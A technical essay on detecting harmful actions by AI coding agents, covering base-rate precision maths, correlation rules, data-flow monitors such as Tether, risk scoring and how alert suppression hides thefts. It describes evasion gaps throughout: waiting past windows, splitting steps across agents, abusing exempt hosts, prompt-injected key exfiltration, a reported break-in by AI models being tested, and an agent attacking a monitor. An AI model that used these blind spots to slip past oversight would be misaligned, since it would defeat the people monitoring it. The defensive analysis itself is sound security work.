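Deletions are even harder to judge. If the user asks the agent to clear out old build files and the agent runs `rm -rf build/`, the event is alarming only to someone who does not know about the request. codeshrew lists `rm -rf` on the wrong path among the main dangers of coding agents, yet the blog's rule for destructive commands covers `dd`, `mkfs`, `fdisk`, `parted` and `shred` but not `rm`. The omission is probably sensible, because programmers and their agents use `rm` all day.

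Restricting the rule to deletions outside the project directory would remove many false alarms. It would still produce one when the user asks the agent to empty a cache in the home directory, and it would miss the loss of a week's unsaved work inside the project. The rule's accuracy also depends on which record it checks. If the agent runs `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` and the variable `OUT` is empty, the shell expands the argument to the path of everything at the top of the file system. The tool call contains only the variable's name, but the kernel's record of the new process contains the actual paths.

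Installing a package can start many programs from one harmless-looking command. Some packages need a shell, a compiler and a downloader to build a component for the user's machine. A rule that alerts whenever an installer starts a shell will therefore match much ordinary work. Elastic lists builds, package installations and approved scripts as sources of false alarms in its rules for agents. Checking whether the same shell then read the cloud keys would reduce these matches, but that requires correlation, which means judging several events together.

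A rule that judges a single event can sometimes distinguish harmful from harmless behavior if it checks a more informative field. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports on a detector for agents that leak information from their stored memory. Among harmless sessions, the detector flagged exactly those in which the agent looked something up in memory before sending a message, such as looking up a project deadline and emailing it to the team. Models did this at different rates, so the detector's false-positive rate varied by model. The harmful and harmless sequences differed only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignored by design. A rule with a list of the company's own addresses could separate many of these cases by examining the sending event alone.

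### The base-rate argument

Even a rule that is usually right can produce mostly false alarms when the events it looks for are rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, testing 10,000 people produces about one correct positive and 100 false ones, so a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

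For a monitor, let *p* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* sessions, *N·p* are harmful and *N·p·r* of them produce an alert. The other *N·(1 − p)* are harmless and produce *N·(1 − p)·f* alerts. Precision is the first number of alerts divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels out:

**precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)**

Suppose the organisation with 10,000 sessions a day, 2 of them harmful (*p* = 0.0002), uses a monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. The monitor produces an average of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct alerts and 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alerts a day, for a total of about 102 alerts with a precision of 1.8%.

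| Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 2.0 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 10 | 15.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.01% | 1.8 | 1 | 64.3% |
| 0.45 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8.3% |

Perfect recall barely changes the precision, whereas a tenfold cut in false positives raises it more than eightfold. The reason is that the ratio of correct to false alerts equals *p*/(1 − *p*) × *r*/*f*. Doubling *r* and halving *f* have the same effect on this ratio, but *r* cannot exceed 1, so raising it from 0.9 improves the ratio by a factor of 1.11 at most, while *f* can fall by a factor of 100 or more. For half of all alerts to be correct, *f* has to be about 0.018%, or fewer than two false alarms a day.

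The monitor's purpose is to catch harmful sessions, and higher precision can come with more misses. The last row of the table has more than four times the precision of the first, but the monitor misses more than one harmful session a day instead of one every five days. An organisation that lowers *f* by making its rules stricter has to check how much recall it loses. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues for analysing false positives as thoroughly as true ones. This can reduce *f* with less loss of recall, because one nightly build may account for a large share of the false alarms.

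Axelsson applied the formula to a small computer installation with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even with perfect recall, the false-alarm rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alerts to be correct. He compared this rate with published test results and found that the anomaly detectors' rates were at least ten times too high, while some signature detectors came close.

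Monitors for agents may be far from such rates. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites other researchers' finding that formal monitors raised alerts on 29.3% of harmless recorded agent runs. At that rate, the example organisation would receive about 2,930 alerts a day, and fewer than two would be correct.

### Testing the argument's premises

Axelsson acknowledged that his unit of analysis, ten audit records, was a weak point and chose it partly for convenience. A session is a better unit for agents because a reviewer judges the session as a whole. But a single-event rule has many chances to be wrong in each session. King and colleagues recorded about 3,500 kernel events per session on average. If false matches were independent, a rule would have to match no more than about one harmless event in 350,000 to keep the false-positive rate per session at 1%. Real false matches tend to cluster, because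 a script that triggers a rule once often triggers it fifty times. The false-positive rate per session is therefore lower than independence would suggest, but one flagged session can produce many alerts.

Counting by session can also make a rule look more accurate than it is. If an agent legitimately reads the cloud keys in the morning and a malicious package steals a customer database that afternoon in the same session, the alert about the keys counts as correct. The alert may lead a reviewer to the theft, but only if they read past the event it flagged.

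Real base rates depend on what counts as harm. Li and colleagues report that Uber's monitor processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, about as many as in the example. One of its rules searches prompts for passwords and keys that an employee is about to send outside the company. Over hundreds of thousands of sessions, this rule found 206 real credentials and raised 6 false alarms. If each credential came from a different session, between 0.02% and 0.1% of sessions contained one. Most of these cases were accidents, and Li and colleagues say that other kinds of attack were exceedingly rare. The example's base rate of 0.02% may therefore be too high for deliberate harm.

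The same figures show that a rule about a single event can have high precision at a very low base rate. Six false alarms in at least 200,000 sessions is a false-positive rate of 0.003% or less, and the precision was 97.2%. The rule is this precise because a prompt either contains a working key or does not, the text of a key is easy to recognise, and nobody has to infer the agent's purpose. Li and colleagues do not report how many credentials the rule missed.

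Base rates also vary within an organisation. Sessions in which the agent reads web pages written by strangers are more exposed to prompt injection than sessions in which it only reformats code. In a group of sessions where 1% were harmful, a monitor with the same recall of 0.9 and false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 48%. It makes sense, then, for rules to alert on weaker evidence in exposed sessions and to require stronger evidence elsewhere. The base rate can also jump overnight, for instance when an attacker takes over a popular package and hundreds of agents install it.

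*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that catches 85.2% of failed runs with 86.4% precision on one set of coding tasks. But the monitor predicts task failure, which is presumably far more common than an agent doing harm.

Some false alerts take much longer to review than others, and the formula doesn't account for this. If 90 of the 100 false alerts take a minute each to dismiss and the other 10 take half an hour each, the ten slow ones account for about three quarters of the six and a half hours of work. At Uber, false alarms came largely from sessions with a lot of context, such as the analysis of a large codebase, and these are probably slow to review. Fifty alerts from the same build script may take little longer to review than one. Halving the number of alerts may therefore save very little time if the slow ones remain.

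*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same low base rate and notes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes the detection system useless. As a compromise, it proposes waiting for further signals before responding. Waiting works better against an intruder who returns over several days than against an agent that can copy a set of keys and send them away within seconds.

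### What published rules cover

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Elastic later published a list matching the stages of the intrusion to rules it already offered.

| Stage | What the rules look for | One of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Entry through a program that processes datasets | The program starts a shell or a downloader | Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server |
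| Collecting credentials | Searches for keys in files and program settings | Environment Variable Secret Collection |
| Using the credentials | Unusual requests to the cloud account or the system that manages containers | Kubernetes Secrets List Across Cluster or Sensitive Namespaces |
| Contacting outside servers | Connections to file-sharing services or unusual addresses | DNS Request to Suspicious File Upload/Download Service |

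The coverage looks broad. Elastic lists 22 rules for the use of stolen cloud and container credentials alone. The list helps teams decide which rules to switch on, and it supports Elastic's view that the agents used mostly conventional techniques.

But a vendor's mapping after the event does not test whether its rules would have detected the attack. Elastic chose the rules when it knew what the attackers had done, and it replayed the intrusion with mock data based on public reports, not Hugging Face's records. The mapping also does not count the false alarms that the rules would have raised on Hugging Face's ordinary work. Elastic says that it does not claim complete coverage and that custom-built agent software might evade the rules.

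The credentials rule described earlier is on the list, but it probably would not have fired, even though its title fits the intrusion. It requires a program name such as `claude` or `codex`. The intruding agents ran elsewhere and acted through the programs on Hugging Face's own machines, so the file events probably would not have contained those names. If the machines ran Linux, as seems likely, the rule would also have received no events for files that a program only read.

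A proper test fixes the rules first and then applies them to both harmful and harmless sessions. King and colleagues ran such a test on Falco's default rules, which were written mainly for servers. They used 4,047 agent sessions, some with tampered tools, hidden instructions or malicious user requests. They translated every rule that they could apply to system calls and scored each session by how many different rules it matched. A randomly chosen harmful session scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

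Typical harmless and harmful sessions in this collection were very similar, because the harmless tasks also involved starting programs, searching files and contacting outside servers. Even so, a language model that the researchers trained on summaries of the kernel records from whole sessions did much better. It reached 92% on the same measure when tested on kinds of attack absent from its training. King and colleagues did not test rules written for agents, such as Prempti's, which may well do better than Falco's defaults.

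## Correlation: rules over a stream of events

A coding agent often has good reason to read a credentials file or to connect to an outside host. When it does one shortly after the other, it may be stealing credentials. Correlation can catch this because it evaluates events or alerts together when they share a grouping key, fall within a time window or occur in a particular order. The grouping key is the field a monitor uses to group events, such as the host, user or session.

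A monitor can check a rule about a single event without memory, but to correlate events it has to store information about earlier ones and eventually delete it. Most correlation failures happen because the monitor never stored the information it needed or deleted it too soon.

### Six forms of correlation

Counting within a window produces an alert when enough matching events with the same key, such as a session ID, occur within a set time. For example, a rule might trigger on 20 reads of credentials files in one session within a minute. This catches an agent that searches a whole home directory for credentials, but not one that already has their paths. If the monitor counts by clock minute, it can also miss a burst that crosses a minute boundary. Fifteen reads just before 2:01 p.m. and 15 just after give two counts of 15, both below the threshold. A sliding window, which looks back 60 seconds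 from each event, gives a count of 30.

Unordered co-occurrence requires several different conditions to match for the same grouping key within the window, in any order. An ordered sequence also requires them to match in a particular order. Requiring an order helps detect stolen credentials, because an agent must obtain credentials before it can send them. It does not help when an agent plants two ways to restart a malicious program, since either could come first.

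All three forms treat events as related because they happened close together in time. Data-flow tracking instead attaches a label to sensitive data and passes the label on whenever a program copies the data. An alert then depends on where the data went, regardless of how long it took to get there.

Summed risk scoring adds points to the total for a host, user or session with each alert, and notifies a reviewer only when the total passes a threshold. Nobody has to foresee the exact combination of events. A provenance graph links processes, files and connections by causal relations such as "started", "read" and "wrote", so an analyst can trace an alert back to its origin or forward to its consequences.

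The deployment session gives different results under each form.

| Form | What the monitor stores | Result in the deployment session |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Times of recent matches | No alert, because the agent read only one credentials file |
| Co-occurrence | Which conditions have matched, and when | Alert on the credentials read and the `.bashrc` edit |
| Ordered sequence | How far each sequence has progressed, and when | Alert on the credentials read followed by the connection |
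| Data-flow tracking | Labels for files and for the agent's context | Alert if the connection could carry the keys to a host that is not approved |
| Summed risk scores | Running total of points | Alert if the total passes the threshold |
| Provenance graph | Processes, files, connections and their links | A path from the package to any later program that it caused to start |

### A sequence rule step by step

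The following rule looks for a credentials read and then an outside connection in the same session within ten minutes:

```
RULE      credentials read, then outside connection
KEY       session
STORE     last_read[session] = time, program and path

WHEN an agent process reads a credentials file:
    last_read[session] = time, program and path of this event

WHEN an agent process connects to a host
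     AND the host is outside the company network
     AND the host is not the model provider or package registry:
    if last_read[session] exists:
        gap = time of this event - time of last_read[session]
        if gap is between 0 and 10 minutes:
            ALERT "{path} read, then connection to {host} after {gap}"

EVERY MINUTE:
    delete each last_read entry more than 10 minutes old
```

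Without the two exempt hosts, the rule would alert on almost every credentials read, because the agent software contacts its model provider throughout a session and installing a public package requires an outside connection. But an attacker might exploit either exemption, for instance by uploading the keys to their own account with the model provider.

Here is how the rule handles the deployment session:

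| Time | Event | Stored state afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00:05 p.m. | Agent reads `deploy/config.yaml` | Empty | No alert |
| 2:00:20 | `cat` reads `~/.aws/credentials` | Read at 2:00:20 | No alert |
| 2:01:10 | Installer connects to the package registry | Read at 2:00:20 | No alert, because the host is exempt |
| 2:03:30 | Agent edits `.bashrc` | Read at 2:00:20 | No alert |
| 2:04:00 | `curl` connects to an outside host | Read at 2:00:20 | Alert, with a gap of 3 min 40 s |
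| 2:10:20 | No event | Ready for deletion | No alert |

The rule raises the same alert whether the agent is testing the deployment or sending the keys to a thief. It leaves out sessions that contain only one of the two events.

Storing only the latest read for each session is enough if events arrive in order, because when that read is more than ten minutes old, all the earlier ones are too.

Events can arrive late, especially when they come from different sources. Suppose the record of the credentials being read reaches the monitor at 2:04:02, two seconds after the record of the connection. When the connection record arrives, the monitor has no stored read, so it produces no alert. When the read record arrives, the monitor stores it and waits for a connection that it has already processed.

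One solution is to hold all events for a few seconds and sort them by timestamp, but this delays every alert and still fails for events delayed longer than the hold. Another is to store recent reads and connections and check for a match whenever either kind arrives. The alert then comes two seconds late instead of not at all. This takes more memory because the monitor has to keep several events per session for ten minutes plus the longest delay it is meant to tolerate.

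A monitor can also expire events too early. If a laptop is offline for 20 minutes and then sends its records all at once, a monitor that measures age by its own clock may delete the read before it processes the connection. It should use the events' timestamps instead, though this also fails if the events come from two machines whose clocks differ by more than the gap between the events.

None of these repairs gives a holding monitor more time. If it must allow or block the connection before the record of the read arrives, that record can help only with the investigation.

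### How much a second condition gains

Suppose the credentials rule alone has a recall of 0.9 and matches 1% of harmless sessions. With 10,000 sessions a day, 2 of them harmful, its precision is 1.8% by the base-rate formula. Suppose also that the connection rule matches 5% of harmless sessions, and that requiring both rules to match lowers recall to 0.8.

If the two rules match independently in harmless sessions, both match in 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of them. That is about 5 false alerts a day against an average of 1.6 correct ones, so precision rises to 1.6 / (1.6 + 5.0), or about 24%. But if half the harmless sessions with a credentials read also have an outside connection, both rules match in 0.5% of harmless sessions. The monitor then produces about 50 false alerts a day, and precision is about 3%.

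Even unrelated actions can be statistically dependent, because a long session gives every rule more chances to match. Suppose half of harmless sessions are short and match neither rule, while the other half are long and match the two rules at rates of 2% and 10%. The overall rates are still 1% and 5%. Even if the rules are independent within the long sessions, both now match in 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.1%, of all harmless sessions.

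| Condition for an alert | Harmless sessions matched | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials read alone | 1% | 100 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| Both, independent | 0.05% | 5 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Both, related only through session length | 0.1% | 10 | 1.6 | 14% |
| Both, connection in half the harmless sessions with a read | 0.5% | 50 | 1.6 | 3.1% |

The ratio of correct to false alerts improves by the following factor:

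**P(connection | read, harmful) / P(connection | read, harmless)**

In the example, the top of this fraction is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. The bottom is 0.05 in the independent case, which gives an improvement of about 18 times, and 0.5 in the dependent case, which gives an improvement of less than two times. So the improvement depends mainly on how rare outside connections are in harmless sessions where the agent has just read the keys, and little on how rare they are across all sessions.

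Harmless connections after a key read are probably common for coding agents, since an agent usually reads cloud keys because it is about to contact the cloud. A more specific condition can recover much of the gain. If nine in ten of those connections go to the company's own cloud account and the monitor can exempt them, the bottom of the fraction falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and precision returns to about 24%. Exempting the whole cloud provider would be easier, but it would miss an attacker who rents storage from the same provider.

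Broad combinations can even produce more false alerts than a single rule. If 20 rules each match 1% of harmless sessions independently, a monitor that alerts when any two of them match will flag about 1.7% of harmless sessions. Requiring any three to match lowers this to 0.1%.

### What correlation misses

The ten-minute rule misses an agent that reads the keys, runs a 12-minute build and then connects to the attacker's server. A malicious script could also evade the rule by waiting 11 minutes.

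A longer window catches these cases but also matches more unrelated events. If harmless sessions make unlisted connections at random, on average once every 200 minutes, the chance of at least one is about 5% in the ten minutes after a read and 26% in the hour after it. False alerts in the independent example would rise from 5 to about 26 a day, and precision would be at most 6.5%, even if the longer window restored recall to 0.9.

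A grouping key can also separate events that belong together. One agent might read the keys and save them in `notes.txt`, and another agent, started an hour later by the same user, might upload that file. Neither session contains the full sequence. The agents might have planned this together, or the second might have found the file in the project directory.

Grouping by user, with a long enough window, would catch it. But if a programmer runs eight agents at once, the rule can match a read in any of them with a connection in any other. If each session independently has a 5% chance of making a harmless connection within ten minutes, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the eight will. It is better to record which agent started which and group only related sessions, though this still misses a read and a connection split between two unrelated agents that share a file.

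Finally, a sequence rule matches only if the monitor records every event in the sequence. If the monitor loses 20% of events at random, as in the earlier example of an overflowing queue, it records both events of a pair 64% of the time and all events of a five-step sequence 33% of the time. Accepting any four of the five steps raises the second figure to 74% but lets more harmless sessions match. An exclusion that discards the credentials alert before correlation has the same effect as a lost event.

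### Testing keys and missing sources

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that checks a program's execution against a formal specification. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) applies it to agents with a system called AgenticRV, whose main idea is to separate event collection from the rules.

Small programs called adapters translate events from different sources into one format. The sources include LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside tools. Adapters contain no rules, and monitors do not depend on where an event came from. Each monitor receives only the fields chosen for it. AgenticRV translates the monitor's verdict into a common form, such as permit or reject, so a team can replace a monitor without changing the agent. Ferrando acknowledges that earlier systems for robots and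 chatbots used the same separation.

He also states exactly when the chosen fields are sufficient. Let *h* and *h′* be two possible histories, obs(*h*) the part of a history that the monitor receives, and *b*(*h*) the correct answer. The fields are sufficient if

**obs(*h*) = obs(*h′*) implies *b*(*h*) = *b*(*h′*)**

If two histories have the same values in the fields the monitor records but need different answers, no rule based on those fields can be right about both. This happens in the deployment session when the record omits who owns the outside host.

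In one experiment, an agent had to get approval for an incident before sending a report about it. The test sequences contained six unsafe reports and two safe ones. Ferrando kept the monitor for the report's text and destination the same and varied only what the approval monitor received.

| Events for the approval monitor | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
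| LangGraph and MCP, grouped by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the incident's identifier | 1 | 0 |
| MCP only | 0 | 2 |

Without the identifier, the monitor counted approval for one incident as approval for another. Without LangGraph's events, it received no record of any approval and blocked both legitimate reports. The credentials rule has the reverse errors, because reading credentials makes a later action suspicious, while an approval makes it acceptable. With that rule, a key that is too broad causes false alarms and a missing event causes a missed detection.

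AgenticRV can also measure its windows in steps instead of minutes. In another test, the agent could repair a system only if it had received approval within the last six steps and saved a checkpoint within the last three. Only events that reach the monitor count as steps, so filtering out routine events to save time also makes old approvals look more recent.

AgenticRV only partly handles late events. It processes events in the order they are delivered, not by timestamp, and does not address clock synchronisation. If it detects a gap in delivery, it marks the monitor as out of sync instead of relying on old state.

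These tests show that the mechanism works but give little evidence of how often it would catch harm, because Ferrando scripted the sequences and chose the rules, and a language model selected the actions in only four demonstration runs.

### Following data instead of time

Tether, the holding monitor by Sistla and colleagues, has no time window. Besides the sensitivity label of each file, it stores a label for the agent's context (the text that the model has received so far) and the agent's privileges. Each action changes the labels in a fixed way. Leaving aside the labels of folders, the main changes are these:

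| Action | Change in labels |
|---|---|
| Read file A into the context | The context takes the stricter of its own label and A's |
| Copy file A over file B | B takes A's label |
| Write text from the context to file B | B takes the stricter of its own label and the context's |
| Delete file B | B's label returns to the least strict level |
| Upload file A | No change, but the policy checks the labels first |

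In the earlier example, Tether blocked the upload of a status report after the agent had copied a confidential inventory over it. If the agent then copies a public template over the report, the label becomes public again and Tether allows the upload. If the agent overwrites the report with a new sentence, the label stays sensitive, because writing can raise a label but not lower it. This can cause a false alarm, since the file may no longer contain any of the inventory.

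Sistla and colleagues point out that labels follow the data through any number of temporary files, whereas a monitor that searches a log of past events can follow data through only a fixed number of copies.

However, system calls do not show which data a program used. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. A `grep -r` search of the whole disk opens every secret file it reaches, so Tether counts them all as read by the agent and blocks later actions. This caused 17 of the 74 false positives in the tests. Another 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 from contact with undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues consider these last 57 blocks justified, which is fair under their policy, but a user would still have to deal with them.

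Across both benchmarks, Tether caught 100% of the attacks and blocked 4.7% of harmless runs, while Claude Code's auto mode, in its default configuration, caught 91.6% and blocked 9.7%. The comparison favours Tether because the test included only runs that Tether could trace. The researchers also refined Tether's policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so its false-positive rate on unfamiliar tasks may well be higher.

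Even 4.7% is high for a monitor that blocks actions. In the organisation with 10,000 sessions a day, such a monitor would interrupt about 470 harmless sessions and at most 2 harmful ones. Sistla and colleagues note that most of the actions blocked in real use would be harmless.

They also had an agent deliberately attack Tether. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as they closed gaps, such as a failure to track hard links. The final result is encouraging, but ten tasks are too few to show that no gaps remain.

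### Learning sequences from past runs

A monitor can also learn its sequences from recordings of past runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* describes a method that turns these recordings into a finite-state machine, a diagram of states connected by arrows. Each state represents the kind of action the agent took last, such as searching or editing, and the arrows show which kinds have followed which. The method reduced 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software, to a diagram with only 25 states.

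The diagram keeps no history before the latest action, so the monitor adds running measures, including how much the agent repeats itself. At its strictest threshold for repetition, the monitor caught 11.3% of the failed SWE-agent runs, with no false alarms. A looser threshold gave the 85.2% recall and 86.4% precision mentioned earlier.

The second result is much weaker than it looks because 84.3% of runs failed, so flagging every run would have given 84.3% precision and perfect recall. The published figures imply that the looser threshold also flagged about 72% of successful runs.

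The result without false alarms is more useful but is based on few cases. Only about 63 of the roughly 400 test runs succeeded, and zero false alarms in 63 runs is consistent with an actual false-positive rate of nearly 5%.

The monitor did worse on other datasets, even with rules learned for each one. Its precision was 31% on retail customer-service tasks and 16% on another set of coding tasks. Repetition is also not a consistent sign of failure. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, but in a set of web-browsing tasks the successful runs looped more.

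Such a monitor may still save money by stopping a stuck agent. It is less suited to finding attacks, because an attack can consist entirely of familiar steps in a familiar order. The paper acknowledges that a run designed to keep the usual pairs of consecutive actions can fit the diagram.

### Adding up risk scores

Suppose a credentials read adds 40 points to a session's total, a change to `.bashrc` adds 30, an unlisted connection 20 and a package installation 10. The deployment session includes all four events and totals 100 points, so with a threshold of 80 it produces one alert instead of four. But a build script that triggers a 5-point rule 20 times also reaches 100. Counting each rule only once per session reduces the script's total to 5.

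This approach, known as risk-based alerting, spread among users of the security software Splunk after 2018, mostly because of reports from individual companies. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested it more systematically. The researchers gave each alert a score and measured how well the scores ranked alerts caused by attacks above false ones, without setting a threshold.

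The researchers used eight datasets of alerts from five environments. One came from a software company's production servers, where 15,060 alerts accumulated in about six days, including those from an attack the researchers staged. The others came from test networks, mostly with simulated users. The table gives the average probability that a true alert ranked above a false one, where 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing.

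| Basis for the ranking | Average over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Severity of the rule | 0.72 |
| Number of alerts on the same machine, one-minute window | 0.81 |
| Number of different rules on the same machine, one-hour window | 0.87 |
| Rarity of the alert, one-day window | 0.48 |
| Irregular timing, one-day window | 0.57 |
| Weighted combination of all five | 0.92 |
| The same combination, using only earlier alerts | 0.75 |

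For each dataset, the researchers tuned the combination's weights on the other seven, which makes the result more credible than if they had tuned and tested on the same data.

In one dataset, only 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, while the top tenth of a ranking by severity would have contained about 29. The combined ranking is therefore much better for a team that can review only a tenth of its alerts. The team would still read about 919 alerts to find those 43, so fewer than 5% of the alerts it reviewed would be true.

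The score of 0.92 depends on alerts that come after the one being ranked as well as before it. With a one-hour window, the monitor has to wait 30 minutes before it can finish scoring an alert. Using only earlier alerts reduces the average to 0.75, hardly better than severity alone. Uetz and colleagues call the 30-minute delay manageable, but that seems too generous for an agent that can send out a set of keys in seconds. The delay matters less when people review sessions after they have ended.

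The datasets also differ from agent monitoring. They concern attacks on company networks, and in one of them 98% of the alerts were true. Counting different rules works well if ordinary activity triggers only one or two of them, but a long, harmless coding session may trigger many. An attacker who knows the method can spread an attack over more time than the window covers. Uetz and colleagues did not test whether the ranking reduced analysts' fatigue, and they assumed that every alert takes equally long to review.

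### Provenance graphs and earlier correlation systems

Provenance graphs can connect events that a process tree or a session key separates. If the malicious package in the deployment session adds the line to `.bashrc`, the graph contains this path by the next morning:

```
package installer -> install script -> .bashrc -> user's terminal
                  -> new program -> outside host
```

The process tree ends with the install script, but the graph continues because the script wrote a file that the terminal later read. In the same way, the graph can connect the agent that saved the keys in `notes.txt` to the agent that uploaded them.

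Most of these ideas are older than AI agents. In 2004, Fredrik Valeur and colleagues described a general process that merged duplicate alerts, grouped related ones and looked for attacks with several stages. HOLMES, a 2019 system, matched kernel records to typical stages of an attack and connected the stages using the flow of data between processes and files. NoDoze, also from 2019, ranked alerts by how unusual the surrounding chain of events was. Uetz and colleagues classify NoDoze as a method that needs system records as well as alerts.

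Keeping those records takes a lot of storage. King and colleagues recorded an average of about 3,500 kernel events per agent session. At that rate, 10,000 sessions a day produce about 35 million events, and a graph must keep many of them to link this week's connection to last week's package.

Long-running processes also create false links. If a process reads 100 files and then writes 100 others, the kernel records do not show which inputs affected which outputs, so a graph that includes every possible flow has 10,000 links. An agent's main process is an extreme case because it sends much of what it reads to the model, and the model's response determines what it does next. Almost any file it read early in the session could therefore have influenced almost any later action.

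## Alert suppression and what it hides

Correlation still produces many false alerts when harmless sessions contain the same steps as a theft. Teams usually respond by suppressing some of these alerts. Suppression is any setting that keeps a matched condition from reaching a reviewer as a separate alert. It takes effect before anyone examines the new alert, so it can hide harmful actions along with harmless ones.

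| Form | What it does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Merging duplicates | Combines alerts that have the same values in chosen fields | Differences in the other fields |
| Rate limiting | Shows the first alert for a key and withholds later ones for a set time | Anything new after the first alert |
| Exclusion | Stops a rule from matching a named program, path or user | The alert itself |
| Raised threshold | Requires more matching events before an alert | Every case below the new threshold |
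| Lowered severity | Moves the alert down the reviewers' queue | A review, if the team rarely opens such alerts |
| Maintenance window | Pauses notifications during planned work | Time, because nobody reads the alert until later |
| Automatic closing | Marks the alert as resolved without a reviewer | A person's judgement of the alert |

Some of these settings hide more than their names suggest. Microsoft Sentinel, a security-monitoring service, offers a rate limit that stops a rule from running for up to 24 hours after it produces an alert. An alert about one laptop therefore stops the rule for every machine it covers. When the rule resumes, it can find the events it missed only if it searches far enough back.

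Sentinel also applies thresholds separately to each run of a rule. Suppose a rule runs every five minutes, searches the last five minutes of events and needs 20 credential reads to produce an alert. An agent that makes 15 reads every five minutes could make 180 an hour without triggering an alert.

Teams that close alerts automatically often rely on another program's verdict, for example by closing every alert that the security software on a machine has marked as "mitigated". The Hacker News (2026) reports on memory scans that followed 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. The security software had already marked 51% of the infected machines as mitigated. The share of "mitigated" machines that are still infected may be much lower than 51%. The figures come from Intezer, which sells a product that investigates such alerts and so benefits if customers distrust other products' verdicts.

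### Hidden alerts and missing alerts

Some settings hide an alert but keep its record, while others prevent the alert from being created. Vendors use the same words for both. In Splunk's software, "suppression" hides alerts that are on record and "throttling" prevents new ones. In Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives*, "alert suppression" means recording the first alert and merging later matches into it.

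| Setting | Alerts on record | Alerts that reach a reviewer's queue |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic: snoozing a rule's notifications | All | All, but without a notification |
| Elastic: alert suppression | The first | The first |
| Elastic: exception | None | None |
| Splunk: suppression | All | None |
| Splunk: throttling | None for throttled events | None for throttled events |
| Amazon GuardDuty: suppression rule | All, for 90 days | None, unless someone opens the archive |

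A maintenance window in Elastic's software has the same effect as snoozing but covers every rule in a workspace by default, according to Elastic's *Maintenance windows*. The rules keep producing alerts, so the team can review them in the morning, but that may be too late if an agent sent out a set of keys at 1:00 a.m.

The difference between hidden and missing alerts matters most in an investigation. Suppose a team learns on Friday that the package `deploy-tools` has been malicious since Monday, and wants to find every session in which an agent read the cloud keys. If the team had only snoozed the credentials rule, it can search the week's alerts. If an exclusion covered those reads, the team has to rerun the rule without the exclusion on the raw events, provided nobody has deleted them. In the example organisation, that means about 35 million events for each day.

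Suppression can also cancel automatic responses. GuardDuty, which looks for threats in Amazon cloud accounts, can scan a machine for malware after certain alerts. AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty* explains that a suppressed alert does not start this scan or reach Amazon's other security services.

### A rate limit that hides another agent's alert

Suppose two agents work on the same build server, and the credentials rule has a limit of one alert per key every 24 hours.

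| Time | Event | Key: rule and host | Key: rule, host and session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 a.m. | Agent A reads the cloud keys to deploy a program, as its user asked | Alert | Alert |
| 11:30 a.m. | Agent A reads them again for the same deployment | Hidden | Hidden |
| 3:00 p.m. | Agent B follows a hidden instruction on a web page and reads the keys to send them away | Hidden | Alert |

With the first key, the reviewer correctly dismisses the 9:00 alert and receives nothing about agent B. Elastic's software has a default setting that reduces this risk. When the reviewer closes an alert, its suppression window ends, so the next match produces a new alert. This helps only if the reviewer closes the earlier alert in time, and an administrator can turn the setting off.

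It is possible to estimate how often the first key hides a harmful alert. Suppose a host produces *m* harmless alerts a day on average, at random times. After each visible alert, the limit hides everything for one day, and the next harmless alert then arrives after 1/*m* days on average. The host is therefore under suppression for this share of the time:

**1 / (1 + 1/*m*) = *m* / (*m* + 1)**

If 1% of agent sessions match the rule, a laptop that runs 20 sessions a day produces 0.2 harmless alerts a day, and the limit hides a harmful alert about 17% of the time. At the same match rate, a build server that runs 500 sessions a day produces five harmless alerts a day, and the limit hides a harmful alert about 83% of the time.

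The limit hides false alerts at the same rate as correct ones. If all 10,000 daily sessions ran on 20 such servers, false alerts would fall from 100 to 17 a day and correct ones from 1.8 to 0.3. Precision would stay at 1.8% while recall fell from 90% to 15%, the same result the team would get by discarding five of every six alerts at random.

Adding the session to the limit's key avoids this loss. A script that triggers the rule 50 times in one session still produces only one alert, and recall and precision stay the same because both count at most one alert per session. But if the agent legitimately reads the keys in the morning, the limit will hide a malicious package's read in the same session that afternoon. Adding the program and file path to the limit's key separates the two reads, unless the package uses the same program. Adding the process number as well would make the limit nearly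 useless, because each new command has its own number, so its alert would rarely merge with another.

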